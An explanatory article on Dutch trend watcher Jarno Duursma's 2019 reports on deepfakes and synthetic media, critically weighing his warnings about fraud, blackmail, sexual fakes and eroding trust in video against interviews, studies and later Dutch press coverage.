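# Jarno Duursma's reports and warnings on synthetic media and deepfakes

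## Who is Jarno Duursma, and what are the 2019 reports?

Jarno Duursma is a Dutch trend watcher, author and professional speaker who explains digital technology to general audiences. In September 2019, three years before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known, he published two free Dutch-language reports on the technology, which learns from existing images, recordings or texts and then produces new ones. The longer report, *Machines met verbeeldingskracht* ("Machines with imagination"), covers the field as a whole, and much of it is enthusiastic. The shorter one, *Deepfake technologie*, subtitled *The Infocalypse*, is about deception through realistic fakes of people saying and doing things they never said or did.

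### Career

Duursma reports on technology that other people build. He writes in *Speaker AI*, the web page that advertises his talks, that he has followed AI since 2014 and spoken about technology since 2015. In October 2017, the Dutch publisher Haystack published his book *De digitale butler* ("The digital butler"), on the opportunities and threats of AI. Its theme is that AI systems are taking over human skills such as looking, listening, speaking and reading. Duursma presents the 2019 reports as a sequel that adds imagination to the list.

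Most of the available information about Duursma's standing comes from Duursma himself. His site lists four management books, a podcast, appearances in the national media and opinion articles for the newspapers FD, NRC and de Volkskrant. He also writes a newsletter on AI, which he says has more than 29,000 subscribers. An event announcement, Noorderlink's *Jarno Duursma*, credits him with over 1,500 talks, in wording that he probably supplied. Computable, a Dutch trade publication for the IT sector, puts the number of books at about five. It confirms that he regularly writes opinion pieces for de Volkskrant and NRC, but not his audience figures.

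### The two reports

The first and longer chapter of *Machines met verbeeldingskracht* is about what generative software can do for people. Duursma covers generated images, computer-generated celebrities, text and audio, mostly through examples. The chip company Nvidia built a system called StyleGAN that produces photographs of people who do not exist. The French art collective Obvious used similar software to make a portrait that Christie's expected to sell for $10,000 and sold for $432,500. In a campaign against malaria, the footballer David Beckham appears to speak nine languages because software fitted his lip movements to other people's voices.

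Marcel van Gerven, a professor of AI in Nijmegen, describes a more ambitious use in an interview. His group showed volunteers photographs of faces in an MRI scanner and trained a system to link patterns of brain activity to particular faces. Given new brain data, the system drew the face the volunteer had been looking at, and Van Gerven says the drawings captured the person's identity reasonably well. The long-term aim is to help people with complete paralysis communicate again. Duursma cites such cases as evidence for his main thesis, that these systems are "idea machines" which can speed up work in design, science and medicine by generating variations faster than people can.

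The second chapter of the larger report covers deepfakes. Duursma describes the separate 48-page deepfake report as a textual adaptation of the larger one, so people who read only the shorter report get the warnings but miss most of the arguments for the technology.

Duursma based both reports on secondary sources and interviews, without experiments or surveys of his own. The 73 endnotes of the deepfake report cite mainly news sites, YouTube demonstrations and Wikipedia, along with a few academic papers. This method let some errors through. For example, he dates the painter Salvador Dalí's death to 1982, but Dalí died in 1989. It also means that the reports fairly reflect what a well-read layman could know in September 2019. Duursma promises to distinguish what was already possible from his own speculation.

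The interviews are the original material. The longer report has nine and the deepfake report four:

- Sander Duivestein, a trend watcher at the IT company Sogeti
- Mark Wiebes, innovation manager at the Dutch national police
- Joost Schellevis, technology journalist at the public broadcaster NOS
- Lodewijk van Zwieten, a public prosecutor for cybercrime

Wiebes and Van Zwieten spoke in a personal capacity. Schellevis doubts several of Duursma's scenarios, and Duursma prints the doubts.

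Both reports carry a Creative Commons licence (Attribution-NonCommercial 4.0), which lets anyone copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes if they credit the author. Duursma calls the reports independent and says they are meant to inform people, but they also promote his business. Each introduction ends with a reminder that he is available as a speaker on the subject, and the longer report repeats this in large type beside his biography. His speaker page now lists both reports among the reasons to book him. An author who sells talks about a threat has some reason to make it vivid. This is a reason to check his warnings against other evidence, though it does not make them wrong.

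### How a GAN works

Duursma gives most attention to the generative adversarial network (GAN), a technique that a team led by Ian Goodfellow introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples by adjusting many internal settings. The generator makes fakes, and the discriminator sorts real from fake. Duursma explains the process with photographs of hamburgers.

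The discriminator learns what a hamburger photograph looks like from a large collection of real ones. The generator starts with random noise, so its first image is a jumble of pixels, which the discriminator rejects. Training uses that result to adjust the generator's settings slightly in the direction that would have made the fake more acceptable. The discriminator also keeps learning from real photographs and improving fakes, so its standard rises. After many rounds, the generator can turn noise into a picture that passes for a real hamburger photograph without copying any in the collection. Duursma compares the generator to an art forger and the discriminator to a detective.

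Duursma leaves out the mathematics, but it is short. Both networks work on the same quantity, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's training pushes down:

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real photograph, z is random noise and G(z) is the picture the generator makes from that noise. D is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a picture is real, and E is the average over many examples. V is high when the discriminator gives real photographs a value near 1 and fakes a value near 0. The generator affects only the second term, and lowers it by producing fakes that score close to 1. In theory, training ends when the fakes match real photographs so closely that the discriminator gives every picture a score of one half, which is no better than guessing. Duursma reasonably simplifies this by saying that the discriminator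 ends up accepting the fake as real.

A GAN trained only on pictures of cars will never produce a refrigerator, and one trained only on faces with covered ears cannot add the ears. "Imagination" is therefore a generous word for what a GAN does, and Duursma concedes that machine imagination is not yet as extensive as human imagination.

*Deepfakes*, a 2021 study of the legal problems by van der Sloot, Wagensveld and Koops, named GANs and variational autoencoders as the most popular techniques for making deepfakes. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds a picture from it. Diffusion models have since displaced GANs as the leading technique for generating images and video. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from a picture in many small steps, and it needs no second network to train against.

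### Types of fake

The fake videos in the deepfake report differ mainly in how much of the person the software replaces. In a face swap, it replaces the whole face and reproduces the original facial movements exactly. The first deepfakes were face swaps that put celebrities' faces on the bodies of porn actresses. Duursma says the victims were chosen because the software needs pictures to learn from, and there are many pictures of celebrities and politicians online.

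Lip sync changes only the mouth. Duursma's example is a video of Barack Obama in which the lip movements were artificial and the American filmmaker Jordan Peele imitated Obama's voice. Duursma thinks the result was so realistic partly because the system had so little to replace.

Digital puppetry, by contrast, generates a complete head or body that follows another person's movements. In the research video *Everybody Dance Now*, a professional dancer's movements control the image of a scientist, who seems to dance fluently without ever having had a lesson. Researchers in Heidelberg built a similar system for whole bodies that could estimate what a person looks like from the side without a full three-dimensional model.

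Voice cloning has its own chapter because people identify one another by voice as well as by sight. The software learns from recordings of a person and can then say any sentence in that person's voice. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What is a deepfake and what are the different types* (2024) describes the technique in the same terms and identifies it as a particular threat to elections. In 2019 Duursma still thought video was more advanced than voice cloning, but he cited a cloned-voice fraud that had cost a British energy company €220,000.

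For contrast, he adds the shallowfake, or cheapfake, a misleading video made by ordinary cutting, slowing or filtering. The best-known case is a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, slowed down to make her seem drunk. It drew millions of views. Facebook refused her request to remove it, and its founder Mark Zuckerberg later admitted a misjudgement. Duursma notes that such a video strictly falls outside a report on generative AI, but the case is still awkward for him because the smear reached its audience without any AI.

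### What counts as a deepfake

Duursma defines a deepfake as the use of generative AI to create fake information, and adds that the term presupposes bad intentions. His neutral term is synthetic media, which *The future of synthetic media* explains as pictures, videos, texts or sound clips that AI software has created or modified. Deepfakes are then the harmful part of synthetic media.

Common usage is wider. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc traces the use of "deepfake" for synthetic media to a Reddit user in 2017. In February 2026, the Dutch insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars, assumed on its page *Deepfake and fraud* that readers would think first of doctored videos of famous people, often meant to be funny. Van der Sloot and colleagues define a deepfake, regardless of intent, as image, sound or other material that someone has fabricated or manipulated with advanced technical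 means and that is difficult or impossible to tell from the real thing.

These definitions classify some videos differently. The Salvador Dalí Museum in Florida made a lifelike video double of the painter to greet its visitors. This is a deepfake by the Tilburg definition but not by Duursma's, because nobody meant any harm. A crude sex video that a man makes of his former girlfriend is a deepfake by Duursma's definition, because the intent is plainly bad, but it may not be one by the Tilburg definition, because it may fool nobody. Duursma has a point here, since even a poor video of this kind can do great damage, as he observes. But his definition makes all deepfakes harmful by definition, so it cannot help anyone who wants to know how much of the technology's use is harmful. It is also hard to apply, because software can look for traces of manipulation in a file but not for the maker's motive.

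Duursma does not consistently reserve "deepfake" for media made with bad intent. In the longer report he calls the museum's Dalí a "deepfake clone". In the shorter one he writes that people who paste their own face onto a celebrity's in a phone app have "formally" made a deepfake, though a mostly harmless one. He defines the word on his website without reference to intent, and in *Digital deepfake avatar* he applies it to a digital copy of himself that he had commissioned. His warnings are easiest to follow if readers take "deepfake" in its common sense and establish bad intent case by case.

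### Where "infocalypse" comes from

In the deepfake report, Duursma writes only that "some" people already speak of an infocalypse, but an endnote links to a BuzzFeed News article about Aviv Ovadya, an American engineer who gave the word its present meaning. Timothy C. May, an early campaigner for private encryption, had already used the word in 1988 to make fun of alarm about technology. His "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse" were the terrorists, drug dealers and child pornographers whom officials invoke when they want to restrict cryptography.

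Ovadya was serious. In a BuzzFeed article excerpted by Art of the Prank in *Aviv Ovadya and the Coming "Infocalypse"*, Charlie Warzel reports that Ovadya gave a presentation called "Infocalypse" to technologists in the San Francisco area a few weeks before the 2016 US election. Ovadya later told the Brunswick Review that the most common response at the time was to deny that there was a problem. In *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, Ovadya (2018) spells the word "infopocalypse" and defines it as "a catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas".

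Duursma's definition is an extreme devaluation of the reliability of information, which sets in once people can no longer trust their eyes and ears online. Ovadya's definition is similar, but the two men emphasize different causes. Ovadya began with misinformation on social media, where platforms reward sensation and division over accuracy, and saw AI fakery as the next threat to a system already in trouble. Duursma also mentions the platforms, but he considers the quality of the fakes the decisive change.

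## What did Duursma warn would happen, and does the argument hold?

Duursma warned that fakes would become so common and so convincing that people would stop trusting genuine recordings too. He explained why he expected fakes to multiply faster than anyone could correct them, and listed the harms that would follow. The four professionals he interviewed accepted some of his scenarios and doubted others.

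### Why fakes would multiply

Duursma calls the situation in 2019 a "perfect storm" because fakes were cheap to make, easy to spread and sure of an audience. Making a deepfake video took only a €1,000 gaming computer and pictures of the victim, who could be a politician, a neighbour or a former girlfriend. People who could hardly program could follow online manuals and get answers to their questions on forums. Sander Duivestein, the trend watcher at Sogeti, says that deepfakes make it as easy to produce a fake video as to tell a lie.

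That was not yet true, and Duursma partly admits it. An app could easily paste a user's own face onto a film star's, but convincingly showing someone else doing something they never did still took time and effort. In *Deep Fakes*, the paper Duursma recommends for further reading, the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) describe a New York Times reporter who tried it. Using 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, he produced only a semi-realistic video. He needed an experienced helper to make a realistic one, in which he appeared as the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel.

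Duursma argues that people like to share news that is juicy, negative or fits their prejudices. He adds that attacks on established media, by the American president and by some Dutch parties, have made many people more willing to believe little-known sources. There is good evidence for the first point. Chesney and Citron cite a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, in which users were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. Automated accounts did not explain the difference.

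But those falsehoods spread without deepfakes, so we cannot learn from the study how much a realistic video would add. Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that whether people believe a fake does not necessarily depend on its technical quality. The slowed-down Pelosi video fits that view.

Speed and scale make the problem hard to control. A video can reach millions of viewers within an hour, while police, government and newsrooms still have to find it, check it and publish a correction. If anyone can make such videos, these organizations will have to choose which ones to deal with. Duursma expects that many fakes will never reach them, because the videos will circulate only among religious extremists or opponents of the establishment. The videos could sustain false beliefs in those groups for years.

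Mark Wiebes, the police innovation manager, is calmer. The police already receive many false reports and have to judge each one before they respond. At a crime scene, they must also consider whether someone has planted another person's DNA. If a video seemed to show a group on its way to cause trouble, they would have to establish how real the threat was and avoid being manipulated by the video's maker. Wiebes expects some surprises and some mistakes. His account shows that the police have experience with this kind of deception, but it doesn't resolve the worry about volume, since checking takes staff time even when it works.

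### Unrest and conspiracy theories

The first harm Duursma lists is political. He imagines videos of a Dutch politician taking a bribe, American soldiers burning a Koran, and an FBI employee admitting to fabricating evidence against a member of the Trump family. A hostile state could use such videos to divide a country, and a democracy depends on some agreement about the facts.

Several of these ideas closely resemble examples in Chesney and Citron, who also imagine officials taking bribes and FBI agents plotting against a Trump relative. Duursma probably drew on their work, though he does not cite it at that point. He also names Iran, China, North Korea, the United States and Russia as especially active developers of deepfake video, without a source. Chesney and Citron write that less was known about government research than about private and academic work, though they think it safe to assume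 that states were doing some in secret.

Duursma asked Joost Schellevis, the NOS technology journalist, about a scenario in which a Russian campaign spreads false news of an American soldier throwing a Koran into a toilet, or of protests at the American embassy in Islamabad. Schellevis called the scenario somewhat speculative and too complex. He said people generally use the simplest trick, such as putting an existing photograph in a false context. He thought the technology was more likely to make Twitter bots more realistic, with better texts and profile pictures.

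This is a good objection, because a propagandist has little reason to make an elaborate fake when a simple one will do. But its strength depends on how much work a deepfake takes. If making a tailor-made video takes no more effort than finding an old photograph, a deepfake may be the simplest option.

Duivestein worries most about violence by extremists. His example is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that Democrats were abusing children, with a Washington restaurant at the centre. A man travelled to the restaurant to investigate and fired a rifle there. No deepfake was involved, but Duivestein thinks fake videos would make such theories more convincing.

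In a later blog post, *Deepfakes, een krachtig middel voor complotdenkers* ("Deepfakes, a powerful tool for conspiracy thinkers"), Duursma calls deepfakes the perfect cement for a rickety and incomplete conspiracy story, because its supporters can present fakes as real and dismiss real footage as fake. However, conspiracy thinkers are not necessarily easy to fool. *Conspiracy thinking and social media use are associated with ability to detect deepfakes* (Nas and de Kleijn, 2023) found that people who scored high on conspiracy thinking were better at telling deepfakes from authentic videos. General suspicion may help people spot fakes, but it may also make them reject genuine evidence.

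### Reputation, pornography and blackmail

Some of Duursma's scenarios depend on a fake appearing too late for any correction to undo the damage. In one, a video appears on the evening before a company's stock market launch, and in it the finance director seems to admit that the company has much less cash than its accounts show. In another, a politician seems to make racist remarks just before an election.

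Chesney and Citron call such moments "decisional chokepoints", short periods in which people make irreversible decisions. One example is the draft in American professional sport, in which teams take turns choosing new players. A fake video could make teams pass over a talented player, who could lose millions of dollars even if everyone later recognized the fake. This is the strongest version of Duursma's argument about speed, because people only have to believe the fake until they decide, and a newsroom that exposes it a day after the decision is too late to prevent the harm.

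Sexual fakes were already circulating when Duursma wrote the report. Dionne Stax, a former NOS newsreader, appeared in a manipulated pornographic video. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub was targeted in another after she campaigned for a rape victim. People shared it tens of thousands of times, and Duursma writes that it seriously affected her, both professionally and personally. In the summer of 2019, an app called DeepNude let users turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its makers withdrew it after worldwide protests, but versions soon reappeared online.

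Lodewijk van Zwieten, the cybercrime prosecutor, said that once an app made pornographic deepfakes easy to create, it was only a matter of time before pupils used one to destroy a girl's reputation. But Chesney and Citron quote a user of the chat service Discord who had already made what he called a "pretty good" video of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photographs from her Instagram and Facebook accounts.

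Blackmail works in a similar way. Duursma imagines a company director, a whistleblower or a journalist receiving an email with a demand and a link to a fake sex video. Even a mediocre fake could be effective, because the victim would not want anyone to see it. Chesney and Citron add that victims may pay because they doubt they can disprove the video convincingly or quickly enough. Van Zwieten expects criminals to demand company secrets as well as money.

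Both officials point out that such harm does not depend on deception. Wiebes says that in an extortion case it hardly matters whether the images are real, and Van Zwieten says that the existence of a pornographic fake is enough to harm the girl in it. This complicates Duursma's main thesis that deepfakes are chiefly a threat to the reliability of information, because these victims would be harmed even if the public distrusted every video. Dutch law gave them only partial protection in 2019. According to Van Zwieten, making a fake sex video of an adult at home was not an offence, although distributing it or trying to do so was.

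### The €220,000 phone call

Voice fraud, unlike blackmail, works only if the victim believes the fake. Duursma's main example is the British energy company that lost €220,000 in March 2019. He writes that criminals used an AI system to create the voice of the chief executive of its German parent company. His source is Gizmodo's *Scammer Successfully Deepfaked CEO’s Voice To Fool Underling Into Transferring $243,000*, which relies on a newspaper report.

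According to that report, The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the caller told the head of the British company to pay a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The executive recognized his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and he paid. The fraudsters called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, then called a third time to ask for a second payment. By then the executive had noticed that the reimbursement had not arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number, so he refused. The first payment had meanwhile gone from Hungary to Mexico and other places.

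The evidence that the fraudsters used AI is weaker than Duursma's account suggests. It comes from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, which did not name the companies. Its fraud expert, Rüdiger Kirsch, believed the criminals had used commercial software. He had tried such a product on his own voice and thought the result sounded real. This makes voice cloning plausible but does not rule out a skilled human impersonator. Investigators had found no suspects, and the police had closed the case. The Wall Street Journal nevertheless reports that several officials considered it the first crime they knew of in which criminals clearly used AI.

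Duursma predicts that such fraud will become much more common. He compares it with phishing, in which criminals send emails with harmful links. Many people clicked on the links at first because they did not know the trick, and many still did in 2019. His more inventive scenarios include a journalist receiving what sounds like an accidental call from a politician's pocket, and a cloned voice ordering someone's digital assistant to transfer money.

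Wiebes and Van Zwieten both take voice fraud seriously. Criminals were already imitating company directors by email, and Wiebes thinks a voicemail might be more convincing. Van Zwieten expects software that can hold a whole telephone conversation with its victim. Their agreement matters because both men deal with crime professionally, and the scenario only adds a new tool to an existing fraud. The British case supports Schellevis's trust in ordinary checks, because the executive stopped the second payment by looking at the phone number and the bank account.

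### The liar's dividend and apathy

Duursma's most original-sounding warning, about genuine recordings, comes from Chesney and Citron, who call the idea the liar's dividend. Once people know that software can fake a video, a guilty person can dismiss a real one as a deepfake. Chesney and Citron write that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes", so warnings such as Duursma's can add to the problem. Duursma recognizes part of this, since he writes that familiarity with fakes protects people against fraud but also gives wrongdoers a new excuse.

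His example is Donald Trump's 2018 meeting with Vladimir Putin in Helsinki, which took place without aides or note-takers. Duursma asks readers to suppose that a genuine recording emerged showing that Trump was open to blackmail. By 2019, Trump could have called it a deepfake. Chesney and Citron use the same meeting to illustrate the opposite danger, a fake recording in which Trump promises not to act if Russia interferes with certain NATO allies. With so few people in the room, it would be hard to prove either recording real or fake.

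Duursma thinks trust could also fail through apathy. If people encounter too many lies, they may stop caring about any revelation, including the true ones. Journalists would then lose their most powerful weapon, exposure, and companies and governments would have less to fear from them. According to Metro US's *The man who predicted the fake news crisis says something much worse is coming*, Ovadya had earlier described the same reaction as "reality apathy", in which people find that they cannot tell real from fake and give up.

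Apathy would be the more serious of the two. Good evidence can defeat a liar who falsely claims something is a deepfake, because his audience still cares about the answer, but it doesn't help if people have stopped caring. But Duursma offers no data that people were becoming indifferent, and Schellevis would not predict it. He granted that a flood of fake news might damage people's inner compass, but he thought Dutch people were reasonably media-literate, and he worried more about countries with a weaker media tradition.

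Belief in fakes and disbelief in everything can also occur together if people judge videos by whether they like the message, though it may seem contradictory to fear both. Ovadya presented them as alternatives when he asked which harms civilization more, "no one believing anything, or everyone believing lies". Chesney and Citron expect both, because people tend to accept information that suits their existing beliefs and ignore what contradicts them. The same person could then believe a fake about an opponent and reject a real recording of an ally.

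### A more hopeful outcome

Duursma also describes a positive scenario in which people become as used to manipulated videos as they are to flattering photo filters, and the videos lose their impact. News consumers learn to check sources and hear both sides, without becoming cynical. Reputable news organizations gain authority because people turn to them to find out what is true.

He has little confidence in the first part. It requires people to be able and willing to do extra work, and to know that they tend to embrace news that confirms their views. From the interviews, he got the impression that the average news consumer did not yet meet these requirements. Van Zwieten says that people overestimate their ability to spot fakes and have a deep-rooted tendency to believe what they see and hear.

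The second part is more plausible, because it only requires people to know whom to trust. Schellevis does not expect every viewer to be fully media-literate, and he sees this as an opportunity for the NOS, which checks what it publishes. But if, as Duursma says, many people already prefer obscure sources to established ones, a wave of fakes will not necessarily make them switch back.

Duivestein is the most optimistic of the four. He welcomes the pressure on viewers to be critical and on journalists to work harder. More importantly, he regards deepfakes as a small part of a technology that will greatly increase creativity. He expects people to make their own Hollywood films, researchers to find new medicines more easily, and self-driving cars to learn in simulated cities. These benefits don't answer the warnings, since the same software can help a film-maker and a blackmailer, but they do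 explain why he does not want people to judge the technology by its abuse.

### How much is a video worth?

A small calculation with invented numbers helps test the argument about trust. The example is not Duursma's, but it builds on a question he put to Schellevis: what if a video showed a Dutch minister using cocaine, and the minister called it a deepfake?

Suppose 1,000 rumours of this kind are going around and 100 are true. Before seeing any evidence, a sensible person would give each rumour a 10% chance of being true. Genuine videos appear for half of the true rumours, so there are 50. If fakes appear for only 0.1% of the 900 false rumours, there is about one fake, and a viewer who sees a video can be about 98% sure that the rumour is true. If fakes appear for 5% of the false rumours, there are 45 fakes, and the viewer can be only about 53% sure.

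The general formula, with f as the share of false cases in which a fake video appears, is:

Belief after the video = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × f)

If a witness who has not relied on the video then speaks up, and would be ten times more likely to do so if the rumour were true than if it were false, belief in the rumour rises again to about 92%.

| Evidence | False cases with a fake video | Belief that the rumour is true |
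|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| Video | 0.1% | 98% |
| Video | 5% | 53% |
| Video and independent witness | 5% | 92% |

Duursma's warning is right about the drop from 98% to 53%. A genuine video loses value when fakes become common, even though the video itself hasn't changed. People trust video partly because it has been expensive and slow to fake, and the philosopher Don Fallis argues in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that videos will carry less information once faking is cheap.

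The rise to 92% supports Schellevis's reply to Duursma that his newsroom would look for people who had been present when the minister supposedly used the drug. Van Zwieten similarly does not fear false convictions, because a video is almost never the only evidence and prosecutors can leave it out if forensic experts cannot establish that it is genuine. But the method needs a second source. Schellevis concedes that security camera footage could be harder to confirm, and without a witness the viewer in the example remains at 53%.

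The example also separates justified doubt from apathy. Someone who ignores the video stays at 10%, although even a devalued video should move them to 53%. The liar's dividend can also arise when people overestimate how common fakes are. If the real figure is 0.1% but viewers assume 5%, they reach 53% when they should reach 98%, and a guilty minister benefits from the whole difference. This was a real possibility in 2019, because Schellevis saw few deepfakes in his newsroom and could often recognize them by eye.

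How far trust should fall therefore depends on how common fakes become, which Duursma does not try to estimate. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares (2022) replies to Fallis that deepfakes may make false videos more likely and still pose a negligible threat. In the example, doubling the share from 0.1% to 0.2% lowers belief only from 98% to about 97%. The share also differs between kinds of video. In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) argues that deepfakes of politicians' blunders do not undermine what people learn from videos of their friends, though he admits that it is hard to say exactly which videos are similar enough to matter. For this reason, Duursma's claim that people will no longer be able to trust their eyes and ears online is too general.

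Schellevis's reply also has a weakness, because witnesses may become less reliable. Sorell discusses the philosopher Regina Rini, who argues that recordings support testimony because people have more reason to tell the truth when a recording could expose them. If recordings lose that power, lying becomes safer. In the example, if a witness is only three times as likely to speak up when the rumour is true as when it is false, belief in the rumour recovers to about 77% instead of 92%.

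## How did Duursma demonstrate deepfakes, and how did the Dutch press report the subject?

About a year after publishing his warnings, Duursma paid a company to make a digital double of himself, and he was delighted with it. Dutch newspapers were more pessimistic about the technology. In April 2021 many of them reported a deepfake attack on parliament, but the supposed deepfake was a man in make-up. One of the first articles quoted Duursma as its expert.

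### The digital double

Duursma came across Synthesia, a company that sells computer-generated presenters, while researching synthetic media. Its customers can choose a ready-made presenter, type a text and receive a video of the presenter speaking it. Duursma wanted an avatar of himself, and he and the company's director quickly agreed to work together. Duursma's account of the project probably dates from December 2020 or soon after, since he received the avatar in early December and writes that the deepfake report appeared "last year".

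First, a friend put up a green screen in Duursma's office for an afternoon, and Duursma read a script to the camera under professional lighting. He had to read without mistakes, keep his head straight and still seem enthusiastic, which he found difficult. Synthesia then processed the recording so that its software could animate him. The queue was six weeks long, and the copy cost $1,000 on top of a subscription of a few hundred euros a month.

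After that, he could make a new video by typing. The software supported 39 languages but did not translate, so the user had to supply a correct text in each one. Duursma also tried uploading recordings of his own voice, but the lips and facial expressions matched typed text better. He therefore used typed text and one of Synthesia's synthetic voices for his first video, because the software could not yet clone his own.

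Duursma thought the avatar looked almost exactly like him. He found the voice adequate but not yet human, warm or varied enough, and expected it to become monotonous after 15 minutes. He complained that users could not save an unfinished video or preview it. He calls this his "objective opinion", but he was working with the company and addresses some of his suggestions to its director by name. He did not test whether other people could tell the copy from the original.

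He wanted to learn what such a copy could do for himself, for companies and for society, and he hoped eventually to lecture in several places at once. In the meantime he offered clients a ten-minute talk by the avatar, or a one-minute teaser to send to people attending an event. He said he was looking for ways to make information more accessible and to spare professionals from repeating the same explanation 25 times a day, not to replace human contact wherever possible.

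The copy is not a deepfake by Duursma's 2019 definition, because nobody meant any harm. He agreed to it, and viewers see a caption saying that they are not watching a real human. The project also shows little about the danger he had described. Synthesia needed a good studio recording and Duursma's full cooperation, whereas a blackmailer has to use whatever pictures of the victim are available. The avatar could only recite a text, so it could not have taken part in a live video call.

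### Talks and enthusiasm

Duursma also shows examples of the technology in his talks. In a testimonial on his speaker page, Marjoleine Gadella, who coordinates events at the Utrecht arts university HKU, says he gave a lecture there on synthetic media as artificial creativity, with many examples of deepfakes. She found the lecture both interesting and frightening. The deepfake report's title page describes him as a TEDx speaker, but this does not show that he gave a TEDx talk about deepfakes.

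In an interview on the same page, a ten-year-old pupil asks Duursma about his profession. He answers that a speaker can use an audience's attention to sketch scenarios that are inspiring, "or that people find a little bit scary". His writing on synthetic media contains both kinds of scenario.

*The future of synthetic media*, which Duursma wrote or updated after January 2021, is meant almost entirely to inspire. He calls synthetic media the fourth media revolution, after mass media, the internet and social media, and advises readers not to wait too long to seize the opportunities. He suggests that a housing association could explain things to its tenants in their own languages, and that an estate agent could make a separate video for every apartment in a building. Celebrities could rent out their cloned voices, and a car in a television series could appear as a BMW to viewers who like BMWs.

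Some of these ideas have obvious drawbacks. Duursma expects avatars to handle ten thousand customer calls a minute and accepts that they could replace some or all of the staff who now answer simple questions. He also suggests cloning the voices of loved ones so that people can talk to them through a smart speaker after they die, but he doesn't discuss whether the dead person would have agreed.

The "bad scenario" is one paragraph on voice cloning, covering libel, reputational damage, blackmail, identity fraud and the question of whether people own their voices. Elsewhere, Duursma predicts that we will no longer know whether a computer generated something, a human thought of it or it really happened. The deepfake report called this the infocalypse. In the article, the prediction appears in a passage about machines that help people paint landscapes and invent stories, and he does not comment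 on it further.

The tone differs partly because the article is for people who might use the technology and the report is for people who might be fooled by it. When people asked Duursma whether he found digital presenters creepy, he said that he did not, but that he was not blind to the dark side. Someone who read only one of the two texts would get a very incomplete idea of what he thinks.

### Did Duursma change his mind?

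On 30 March 2021, the technology news site Innovation Origins published *Deepfakes: Danger to democracy or creativity for all?*, an interview with Duursma and another technology commentator, Mark van Rijmenam. The article reports that Duursma already saw fakes that were indistinguishable from reality, and it links to a report on the Tom Cruise deepfakes on TikTok. It continues, "Yet he thinks the dangers are overestimated."

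That sentence is the journalist's paraphrase. In the quotation that follows, Duursma says that older people grew up trusting whatever was in the newspaper, but that social media has since let anyone publish untrue information. People have therefore been dealing with unreliable information for some time. He is arguing that deepfakes are less of a break with the past than they seem, not that they are harmless. The article appeared in a series the site made in close cooperation with the Dutch AI Coalition, which may have encouraged attention to the opportunities.

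Even so, his emphasis had shifted. In 2019, he had little confidence that people would learn to cope with manipulated videos, but in the interview he treated their experience with unreliable information as a reason for calm. He offered no new evidence about how well people were coping, so the interview is best read as a qualification of the 2019 report. It does conflict with the report's most dramatic claim, that convincing fakes would cause an extreme loss of trust, because he said some convincing fakes had already arrived.

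Van Rijmenam claimed that pasting someone's face into a video could help them overcome a fear of swimming by implanting a kind of memory. Duursma replied that researchers still had to establish whether the brain works that way.

His later statements are also moderate. In July 2025, a majority of Dutch MPs backed a proposal to give people the copyright to their bodies, faces and voices. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch MPs want citizens to own the copyright to their faces* (2025) summarizes Duursma's comments on it to the broadcaster NOS. He said real and fake were becoming harder to tell apart, but that making "lifelike videos" was still not easy, even with the available apps. He supported legislation because it would make legal action easier for victims, but warned it could restrict freedom of expression.

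Deepfakes have become a smaller part of what Duursma offers. His current speaker page lists nine topics, mostly about work and practical AI tools. None mentions deepfakes, although one covers ethical questions and risks.

### Duursma in the newspapers

There is little confirmed press coverage of Duursma on deepfakes, although his own biography gives the impression of wide media coverage. Most of the confirmed coverage concerns the supposed attack on parliament in April 2021. De Volkskrant asked him to comment. The regional newspaper Dagblad van het Noorden interviewed him as a deepfake expert from Groningen, under a headline saying it was fine that MPs had fallen for the imitation. The Reformatorisch Dagblad referred to him in a general article about the dangers of deepfakes. It is unclear whether any of his own opinion pieces were about deepfakes.

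*Framing van deepfakes in de media en de casus van imitatie-Leonid Volkov*, a master's thesis from Leiden (Neurink, 2024), lists headlines containing "infocalypse", Duursma's favourite word, in de Volkskrant, De Stentor and Trouw between November 2020 and March 2021. The list omits the names of the writers and the experts they consulted. Ovadya had also made the word known before Duursma used it, so the headlines are not evidence of Duursma's influence.

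### Mostly bad news

In the thesis, Neurink studied how the Dutch press framed deepfakes in the months before the parliamentary incident, meaning which aspects of the subject it selected and made stand out. Neurink searched the newspaper database LexisNexis for Dutch-language articles containing the word "deepfake" from 23 November 2020 to 23 April 2021. After removing irrelevant results and duplicates, Neurink had 182 articles and selected 60, spread over the months and over national and regional newspapers. Three of these proved unsuitable, which left 57.

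Neurink sorted the passages about deepfakes into recurring patterns, starting from three that Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson had found in British newspapers. The result was five groups of frames:

| Frame | Typical content |
|---|---|
| Fearful future | Soon nobody will share one reality, and politicians will dismiss genuine footage as fake |
| Vulnerable society | People lack the media literacy to cope with ever better fakes |
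| Prevention | Education, laws and detection software can limit the damage |
| Applications | Deepfakes are useful for satire, therapy or bringing historical images to life |
| Limitations | The technology is not yet good enough |

For the final count, Neurink left out five articles that repeated others under a different headline. The applications frame was dominant in 14 of the remaining 52 articles, and one of the other frames was dominant in 38 (73%). Neurink concludes that the coverage was largely negative, though less so than in Britain. Even the favourable articles almost always mentioned the dangers.

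The figure of 38 somewhat overstates the alarm because it includes articles in the limitations group. Several of those were about RTL Exclusief, a television programme whose deepfake jokes reviewers found unfunny. Complaints that a fake looks bad are negative, but they do not warn that deepfakes threaten truth. The sample is also small and covers only five months.

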